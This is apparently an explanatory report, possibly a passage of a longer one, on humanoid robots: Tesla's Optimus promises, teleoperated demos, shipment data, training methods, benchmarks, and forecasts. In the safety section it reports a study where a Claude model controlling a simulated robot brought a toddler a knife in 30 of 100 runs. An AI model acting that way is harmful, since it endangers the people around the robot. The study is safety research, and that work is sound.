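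If Tesla keeps to this schedule, it will first deliver robots to businesses just as Musk's Davos deadline for public sales expires. Homes are much less orderly than factories, so he will probably miss that deadline even without other delays.

### A million robots and a trillion dollars

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion over ten years. It comes in 12 blocks of shares, each about 1 percent of the company. To earn each block, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one of 12 operating goals.

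One of those goals is to deliver a million robots. Three others are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software and a million robotaxis in service, and the remaining eight are profit targets. Musk could miss the robot goal and still earn 11 of the 12 blocks. Robots may matter more through their effect on Tesla's market value. Musk has said that Optimus will one day make up 80 percent of the company's value, and the required market values would be hard to reach if investors stopped believing that.

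Tesla is partway to two of the goals. By October 2026 it had delivered more than 10 million vehicles and had 1.74 million active software subscriptions, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Making a million robots would take about 38 years at 500 a week, but only 50 weeks at the 20,000 a week that Tesla eventually wants to make at Fremont. The robot goal counts deliveries, so robots that need constant supervision would qualify.

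Before the vote, Musk also used the robots to argue for the award. Longport reported that he told investors he would be uneasy about building a "robot army" without "strong influence" over the company. So he had reasons to make Optimus sound imminent and powerful.

### Who was controlling the robot?

People operated the robots in several well-known demonstrations. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then admitted that it couldn't yet do this by itself. That October, at the launch of Tesla's robotaxi, staff remotely helped Optimus robots serve drinks and talk to guests. Tesla's demonstrations of robots handing out bottles of water also relied heavily on remote operators, according to Electrek.

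The American-Norwegian company 1X is more open about using remote operators. It began taking orders for its household robot, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO that month, a person in another room controlled everything she saw it do. 1X told buyers that they could book a remote operator for chores the robot hadn't learned, which would also give the company training data. Customers might well pay for that, but a person is still doing the housework remotely, and the cost depends on that person's wages.

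Teleoperation is common even in running. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that 38 percent of the teams at Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026 used fully autonomous navigation, so most had at least some human control. The winner navigated by itself, and some robots ran faster than people can.

### Figure, 1X and Agility

Brett Adcock, who runs the American company Figure, said in early 2025 that it might ship 100,000 robots over four years. Omdia estimates that Figure shipped a few hundred or fewer in the first year.

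Figure's best evidence comes from a BMW factory in South Carolina, where its robots spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts for welding. In November 2025 the company reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time. Tesla has not shown comparable work on a production line. But Figure's robots did only one task, and a full-time employee works about 1,250 hours in eight months.

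Agility Robotics has had a paying customer for longer. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO began paying for Agility's robot, Digit, to move plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. By November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 crates, or about 280 per working day if the count began with the contract. Agility announced in 2023 that its new factory in Oregon would have the capacity to build more than 10,000 robots a year, but deployments like GXO's involve a handful of machines.

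In December 2025, 1X agreed to make up to 10,000 robots available over five years to companies owned by the investment firm EQT. Those companies had not yet ordered that many.

### China's lead in shipments

Chinese makers accounted for more than 97 percent of global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Under any of the published totals, makers in all other countries combined shipped fewer than a thousand robots.

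Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ a lot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026)), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000. Many of the figures come from the makers, and trackers may disagree about whether a machine with two arms and wheels is a humanoid. All the trackers report that shipments have grown several-fold in a year.

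The newest count, also from Counterpoint, is that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots from July to September. AgiBot had 28.8 percent of the market, Unitree 26.1 percent and UBTech 19.8 percent, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

| Maker | Announced | Shipped or sold | Work reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Revenue of over 10 billion yuan by 2027 | 9,700 in the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | More than 1,000 robots in Chinese factories, by its own account |
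| Unitree | None given for 2026 | More than 7,000 in the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Mostly research, education and entertainment |
| UBTech | 5,000 factory robots in 2026, raised from 2,000–3,000 | 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 (Modern Robotics) | Car and electronics factories |
| Galbot | None given for 2026 | More than 1,100 in the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Shops and pharmacies |
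| Matrix Robotics | About 1,000 orders; capacity for 5,000 in 2026 | A few hundred made by June 2026 (Chan) | Customers include coffee chains and hotels |

At mid-year, UBTech seemed unlikely to meet its target, but its third-quarter market share implies that it sold roughly 3,200 robots, more than three times as many as in the previous six months. That total includes a new line of robots for reception and guiding work, so it isn't evidence that factories bought the 3,200 robots.

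AgiBot says it has sold more than 20,000 robots. If its figure for factory robots is right, only about one in twenty of these is in a factory. The company expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, so it may soon have as many robots in theme parks as in factories.

### Who buys them

In 2025 more than 85 percent of humanoids went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC. CGTN (2026) reports that entertainment and commercial shows took the largest share, and that manufacturing and warehouses came last on IDC's list of uses.

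The balance has shifted only slightly. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, data collection and research at over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, and service and guidance at about 19 percent. Manufacturing made up 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, about 4,000 robots together. TechNode's report puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but "commercial" can include robots that dance in shopping centres. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

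Some of this demand depends on robots becoming useful later. Data-collection centres buy humanoids to guide them through tasks and record the movements, and makers use the recordings to train the next model. If the training fails, the centres will have no reason to buy more. State-owned enterprises also placed many of China's orders in 2025, according to Chan, and they may be buying partly because the government wants the industry to grow. Private investors have become more careful. Modern Robotics cites a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin that monthly investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October.

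None of these trackers counts robots in unsupervised paid work. A robot that Counterpoint lists under manufacturing may still be in a pilot. In Beijing, customers can pay for a cleaning robot that sorts shoes and folds clothes, but a human cleaner comes with it. Galbot probably has the strongest claim to regular service. Its robots work in about 200 Chinese stores, and Counterpoint says their pharmacy work has moved from pilots to routine operation. That job is also narrow, because a shop can arrange its shelves to suit the robot.

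### What Nvidia gains

Jensen Huang has made broader forecasts than the robot makers, and nobody can yet check whether they are right. In March 2025 he said that factories would widely use humanoids in less than five years, or before March 2030, calling this a "few-years-away problem". He has also promised a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics, but there is no agreed test for whether that has happened.

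Nvidia sells robot makers chips for training their models and a small computer, Jetson Thor, that runs the models inside the robot. It also supplies simulators where virtual robots can practise, and a free model, GR00T, that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Agility, Figure and many of their competitors use some of these products.

Huang told shareholders in June 2025 that robotics was Nvidia's largest opportunity after AI. At the time, cars and robots together brought in about 1 percent of its revenue. Nvidia earns money from companies trying to build useful robots, whether or not they succeed, so Huang would lose much less than Musk if his predicted date were wrong. He also sees the work of many competing robot makers, which gives him an advantage over any one of them.

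### Musk's dates for driverless cars

Musk has been predicting driverless cars for longer than he has predicted humanoid robots. In October 2016 Tesla released a film of a car driving itself and wrote in the caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had mapped the route beforehand and that the film showed abilities customers' cars didn't have.

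In July 2025, Musk expected robotaxis to reach half the US population by the end of the year. In October he cut this forecast to eight to ten metropolitan areas, with no safety drivers in parts of Austin, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. His newest date is 2027, for cars that customers own (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

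| When | What Musk expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None that year |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half of Americans by the end of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | About three weeks late |
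| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027 | Open |

Tesla now has a driverless service. On 3 September 2026, it began using the Cybercab, a car built for the purpose, in Austin. By the end of that month, its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver, according to 苏. Musk was right that Tesla's cars would eventually drive themselves, but his timeline was years too early. His predictions about Optimus could also turn out to be right but years too early.

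### Waymo's sixteen years

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, is a better guide to how long the process takes when it goes well. By October 2010 its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people ready to take over. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. A blind man rode alone in one on public roads in 2015, but the company didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until October 2020, in Phoenix, eight years after Brin's prediction.

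Waymo's ridership grew slowly at first and then very fast. The company was giving about 10,000 rides a week in spring 2023. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the figure was more than half a million. Waymo calculated that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. That distance is over 130 times what Tesla had covered by the end of September.

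Even this service has trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026, but kept its cars running on city streets.

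Google's self-driving cars therefore took ten years to go from a supervised demonstration to a public service in one city, and about six more to reach half a million rides a week. Figure's work at BMW in 2025 is roughly comparable to Google's driving in 2010. On the same schedule, humanoids would begin general unsupervised service around 2035 and become common around 2041, long after the dates Musk and Huang gave.

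That estimate could easily be too late. A car that makes a mistake at speed can kill someone, whereas a slow robot behind a fence can drop a crate and try again, so an employer can accept a much higher failure rate. Robot makers also start with far better AI than Google had in 2010, and they don't need to test on public roads.

It could also be too early. Driving is one task, with three or four controls and a written set of rules, while general physical work is thousands of tasks, many of which need good hands. A robot that works safely behind a fence also avoids the hardest part of the job, working among people. And Waymo succeeded where other companies gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

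## How close are robots to doing general physical work?

Robots can do some simple manual jobs reliably in places arranged for them, but none can yet do general physical work. When Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026, they succeeded in 56 percent of their attempts at three household chores, which Figure had trained them to do elsewhere. Progress became much faster that autumn, when general-purpose language models began to outscore specialised robot models. But that pace has lasted only about three months, and robots are still too slow and clumsy for most manual jobs.

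### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well and without thinking. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard, but they can write down the rules of algebra for a computer. They can't do the same for picking up a wet glass because they don't know how they do it.

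In November 2026, the same month as the Riemann proof, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test in which leading language models controlled a simulated humanoid. No model finished an attempt with even one item of laundry in the washing machine.

But every model could make the robot walk to a goal, and walking is also an ancient skill. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The paradox now applies mainly to hands, and we can't predict from a skill's age how long engineers will need to reproduce it.

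### How engineers train a robot

Nobody can write down the rules for picking up a glass, so engineers now mostly train vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google built the first one, RT-2, in 2023.

Google started with a model that it had already trained on text and images. To train it to control robots, the company built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, people remotely operated the robots in more than 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers. That is fewer than 30 demonstrations per robot per working day, so this kind of data is slow to collect.

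Google then trained the model to output numbers. Given a camera image and a question such as what the robot should do to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", RT-2 produced a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, angle and opening. The robot moved a few inches and took another picture, and the model produced new numbers. A simple task could take dozens of these cycles. The demonstrations had never included Taylor Swift, but the robot moved the can to her photograph because the model had learned from the internet what she looked like.

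The largest version of RT-2 ran on chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Newer systems often use a small, fast network for balance and a larger one to plan what the robot does.

Many developers add a stage of practice. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training its lowest-level controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Engineers vary conditions such as friction and weight between environments so that real conditions fall within the range the controller has practised in. Simulation works well for walking but less well for soft objects such as towels, which are hard to model. Robots can also practise on the real task, using reinforcement learning. ByteDance's GR-RL, which learned partly in this way, threads a shoelace through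 a shoe's eyelets in 83 percent of attempts, but takes about five times as long as a person.

### The strongest experiments

The most useful experiments test robots in places they have never been. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this kind of generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. The company, whose founders include members of the RT-2 team, trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes. In other homes, its robot put clothes in laundry baskets and made beds nearly as well as a model trained in those homes, though it often failed on the first try. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

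Figure's test in September 2026 was larger and had stricter rules. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that the company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, without first collecting any data in those homes. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Partly finished tasks received no credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026).

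For comparison, Figure trained a second model in the same way but without Index, its large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. That model succeeded 9 percent of the time. Because nothing else differed, this is good evidence that robots can learn from recordings of people. But Figure ran the test itself and chose the three chores, so the result doesn't show how well the robots would do other chores.

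| Experiment | Were the homes and objects new? | Trials | Success | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, three household chores | Yes, both | 420 | 56 percent | Four towels in just over five minutes | Any safety intervention counted as failure |
| Physical Intelligence, folding clothes | Yes, in one demonstration | Not published | 95 percent on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans | About a fifth of a person's on simple items, a tenth or less on jeans | Not published |
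| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins for 24 hours | No | More than 850 napkins | 99.4 percent | About 60 percent of a person's | None |
| Google DeepMind, lacing shoes | No | Not published | 70 percent on the easy version, 40 percent on the messy one | About a quarter of a person's | Not published |

DYNA's robot was the most reliable because the napkins it folded were all much alike. DYNA's robots have also folded more than 200,000 towels for paying customers. But they are robot arms, not humanoids, and nobody has sold a comparable service for mixed household laundry.

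In February 2026 Rivière and Denain graded 11 industrial and household tasks by how close robots of any shape were to doing them commercially. Only one, picking and placing varied items in a warehouse, was in regular commercial use. In the laboratory, robots could sort parcels, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom. Five other tasks, including cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish, had serious limitations even in the laboratory. Robots had shown only fragments of the last two, cooking simple meals and assembling flat-pack furniture.

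### What 56 percent means

As with software agents, even a 1 percent failure rate per step makes a robot likely to fail at least once in 100 steps. Suppose Figure's robots had 14 toys to tidy in each attempt and succeeded at this task at their overall rate of 56 percent. Their success rate for each toy would then be about 96 percent, since 0.96<sup>14</sup> is about 0.56. For the model without Index, it would be 84 percent.

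On these figures, Index cut failures from about 16 per 100 toys to 4, a large improvement but a smaller one than the jump from 9 to 56 percent suggests. To tidy 99 rooms out of 100, a robot would still have to fail nearly 60 times less often, on only about one toy in 1,400.

The calculation treats each toy as a separate test, but robots can often recover from a failure. ifeng's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one of Figure's robots missing its last object, changing its angle and trying again. A robot that succeeds at 90 percent of grasps would reach 99 percent if it could retry each failure once with the same chance of success. Retrying works for toys, but not when the first attempt does damage that can't be undone, such as breaking a wine glass or overcooking pasta.

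### Benchmarks

Scores on robot benchmarks depend heavily on whether the robot is real or simulated and whether the task is familiar. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, *NF-VLA* (2026) reports that one model succeeded in 98.35 percent of 2,000 episodes and that π0.5 scored 96.85 percent. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, LIBERO is nearly useless for comparing the best models.

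π0.5 did far worse on real machines. In *LM-X* (2026), researchers trained three models on the same demonstrations of seven real tasks, then tried each task 20 times. Their own model averaged 73.5 percent, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 50.7 percent and π0.5 36.4 percent. Researchers may tune their own model with more care than its rivals, but that can hardly explain a fall of 60 points. The robots differed, and real objects slip in ways that simulated ones often don't.

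*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) is a cheap real-world benchmark that other laboratories can reproduce. On unfamiliar tasks, overall success in each run was between 23 and 34 percent. Robots managed to put bread on a plate about three-quarters of the time, but never managed to shake pepper a specified number of times. The pepper task requires the robot to remember what it has already done, and many robot models choose each movement mostly from the current camera image.

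| Benchmark | Setting | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulated, familiar tasks | 98 percent (*NF-VLA*, November 2026) |
| RoboCasa365 | Simulated household tasks | 57 percent (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), July) |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Simulated humanoid in new rooms | 61 of 100 attempts, by GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) |
| VLA-REPLICA | Real robot, unfamiliar tasks | 23 to 34 percent (*VLA-REPLICA*, May 2026) |
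| RoboDojo-RC | Real robots, hardest tasks | About 10 percent, by the best language model (Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), November) |

GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the simulated humanoid was an average of very uneven skills. The model was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack.

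### Does progress in language models speed up robotics?

General-purpose language models now control robots surprisingly well. In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In a more informative test, reported in Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

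Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many robot benchmarks into an index of progress in robot control and coding. The leading model in October 2024 was π0. For two years, the best model's odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and most of the jump came from Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialised robot models have continued to improve at roughly the older pace.

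Across 21 language models, those with better coding scores mostly controlled robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so this doesn't prove that coding skill causes robot skill. Two pairs of models suggest that the size of a coding gain is a poor guide to the size of the robot gain. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose only 70 points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose 317 points, which multiplies the odds by about six.

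Playground suggests that the companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though public results aren't enough to confirm this. If so, better language models give robotics a strong starting point, but companies still have to train them for robots, and an advance in mathematics or programming would not automatically produce a better robot.

Language models also have weaknesses that specialised models mostly avoid. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four language models beat specialised models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one specialised model at general handling. They recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told them to hold the handles. Astra also has to pause for seconds at a time to think. On RoboDojo-RC, the best language model takes about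 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each of the hardest tasks it completes.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September held for a year, the success rate on those tasks would rise from one in ten to about nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 each. That would be an 81-fold increase in the odds of success. At the slower two-year pace, the rate would reach only about a quarter. Three months of data isn't enough to tell which outcome is more likely. Playground also benefits from excitement about such models because it sells evaluations to companies that build them.

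Language models may help robotics even if they never control factory robots. Williams expects engineers to use Astra to generate training data and simulated environments, and one researcher has already used it to turn recordings of a real robot into a working simulation. This would speed up the robotics work done on computers, but not the wear tests.

### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots' main problem is a shortage of data. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the words and images used to train large models. As a check on the scale, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words.

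Goldberg has also called this a 100,000-fold gap, which would be right if robots had about one year of data. But *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used over 100,000 hours of robot movements, or more than 11 years, which would narrow the gap to about 9,000-fold.

His preferred remedy is to put robots to work and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he works with, has collected 200,000 hours of data from machines that have sorted 100 million parcels. The advantage is that customers pay for the robots while they gather data. But the data are mostly about sorting parcels, and customers won't pay for a robot until it can do something useful.

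Recordings of people are much quicker to collect. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, the equivalent of 2,100 people recording around the clock. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of experience would take about 48 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take less than six. Figure had already used such recordings in *Project Go-Big* to teach a robot to find its way around a home, with no robot demonstrations.

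Years are also a crude measure of data, because a model learns less from a thousand hours of someone folding identical towels than from a hundred hours of varied housework. Astra's success suggests that a model can use much of what it learned from text and images to control a robot, so data from robots may not need to fill the whole gap. The data gap was a strong argument for long delays when Goldberg described it in 2025, but that argument is considerably weaker now.

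### Touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that more recordings will help much with dexterity. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to a Fortune (2025) article on his views. A video of someone threading a needle doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed or when the thread began to slip. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concludes that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however much investors spend on training them.

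Some of the results above fit this argument. Astra nearly always failed to fit a puzzle piece, a task that depends on feeling where the piece catches. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time on average at a set of difficult household challenges, which included turning a key without any force sensing.

Robot makers are responding by building better hands. Figure's latest robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, and its model uses both. This helps with control, but recordings of people still can't provide readings from the touch sensors, so Figure must collect that data with robots.

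There is also direct evidence against Brooks. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. If the claim is accurate, robots can learn at least one delicate industrial task well enough to be useful. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading model's odds on them then rose 21-fold in three months. Brooks is probably right that robots will need a better sense of touch to match human hands, but less dexterous robots may still be able to do a lot of paid work.

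### Safety, batteries and cost

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, according to Scientific American. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres as it falls releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly ten metres. Employers can keep people away from robots, as Amazon does with Vulcan, an arm that handles varied warehouse items at close to human speed. Wheels reduce the danger of falling, but they can't climb stairs. Neither remedy would be enough for a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed.

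The model's decisions can also be dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, often seemingly because it misunderstood its surroundings. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't predict how often accidents would happen in real homes, but they show that a model that behaves well in text can still be unsafe when it controls a robot.

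Batteries are a smaller problem. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours. If a humanoid worked for two hours and charged for one, an employer would need three robots to keep two working. Robots that swap their own batteries would avoid most of that downtime.

The cost of a robot's work depends as much on its speed as on its price. Figure's robot costs about $130,000, or about $7 an hour if it works 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years. If it works at a quarter of a person's speed, it does only five hours' worth of a person's work in a 20-hour day, and each hour's worth costs about $29, before repairs, electricity and supervision.

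Brooks doesn't expect robot prices to collapse as computing prices did, because a machine that lifts real loads can't keep shrinking. In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Brooks allows for a fourfold fall at most. On the figures above, that would lower the cost to about $7, the same as making the robot four times faster. Software that speeds up the robot could therefore lower the cost further than cheaper hardware can. Unitree already sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500, but the G1 is too small to replace a warehouse worker who lifts heavy boxes.

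### Forecasts from people who don't sell robots

People have long predicted household robots too early. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots' hands to improve sooner than their legs, but the opposite happened. In the survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was about six years for a machine that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, and about 12 years for a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over five kilometres. The laundry date passed around 2022, and robots still fold most clothes several times more slowly than people. The running date is 2028, but the robots at Beijing's half marathon in April 2026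 had probably reached that standard already.

The most relevant survey forecast for robots that can do all physical work is the 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence. That milestone also covers all cognitive work, so the date can't show how much of the delay researchers attribute to physical work.

Banks and consultancies publish more specific numbers, but they have a commercial interest in the market they describe. In a report summarised by Fortune (2026), Bank of America expects robots to unload lorries from 2027 but not to reach homes in earnest until the 2040s. The report also cites a projection that warehouses, car makers and other manufacturers will account for 72 percent of humanoid installations by 2027. Manufacturing and warehousing took only about 18 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in little more than a year. Projections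 of the market's size in 2035 vary too widely to be much use. According to Bain, they run from $38 billion to more than $200 billion.

Brooks gives the clearest late forecast, writing in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with "even minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. Unlike most forecasters, he publicly grades his predictions every January, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He also expects many robots called "humanoid" by about 2040, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's machines.

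Brooks's ten-year forecast could prove wrong much sooner. The crate-carrying robots in Georgia have a paying customer but need little dexterity, so they don't contradict it. CATL's robots do need some, and if they already cost less than the workers they replace, the forecast is wrong. Outsiders can't check this unless CATL publishes its costs.
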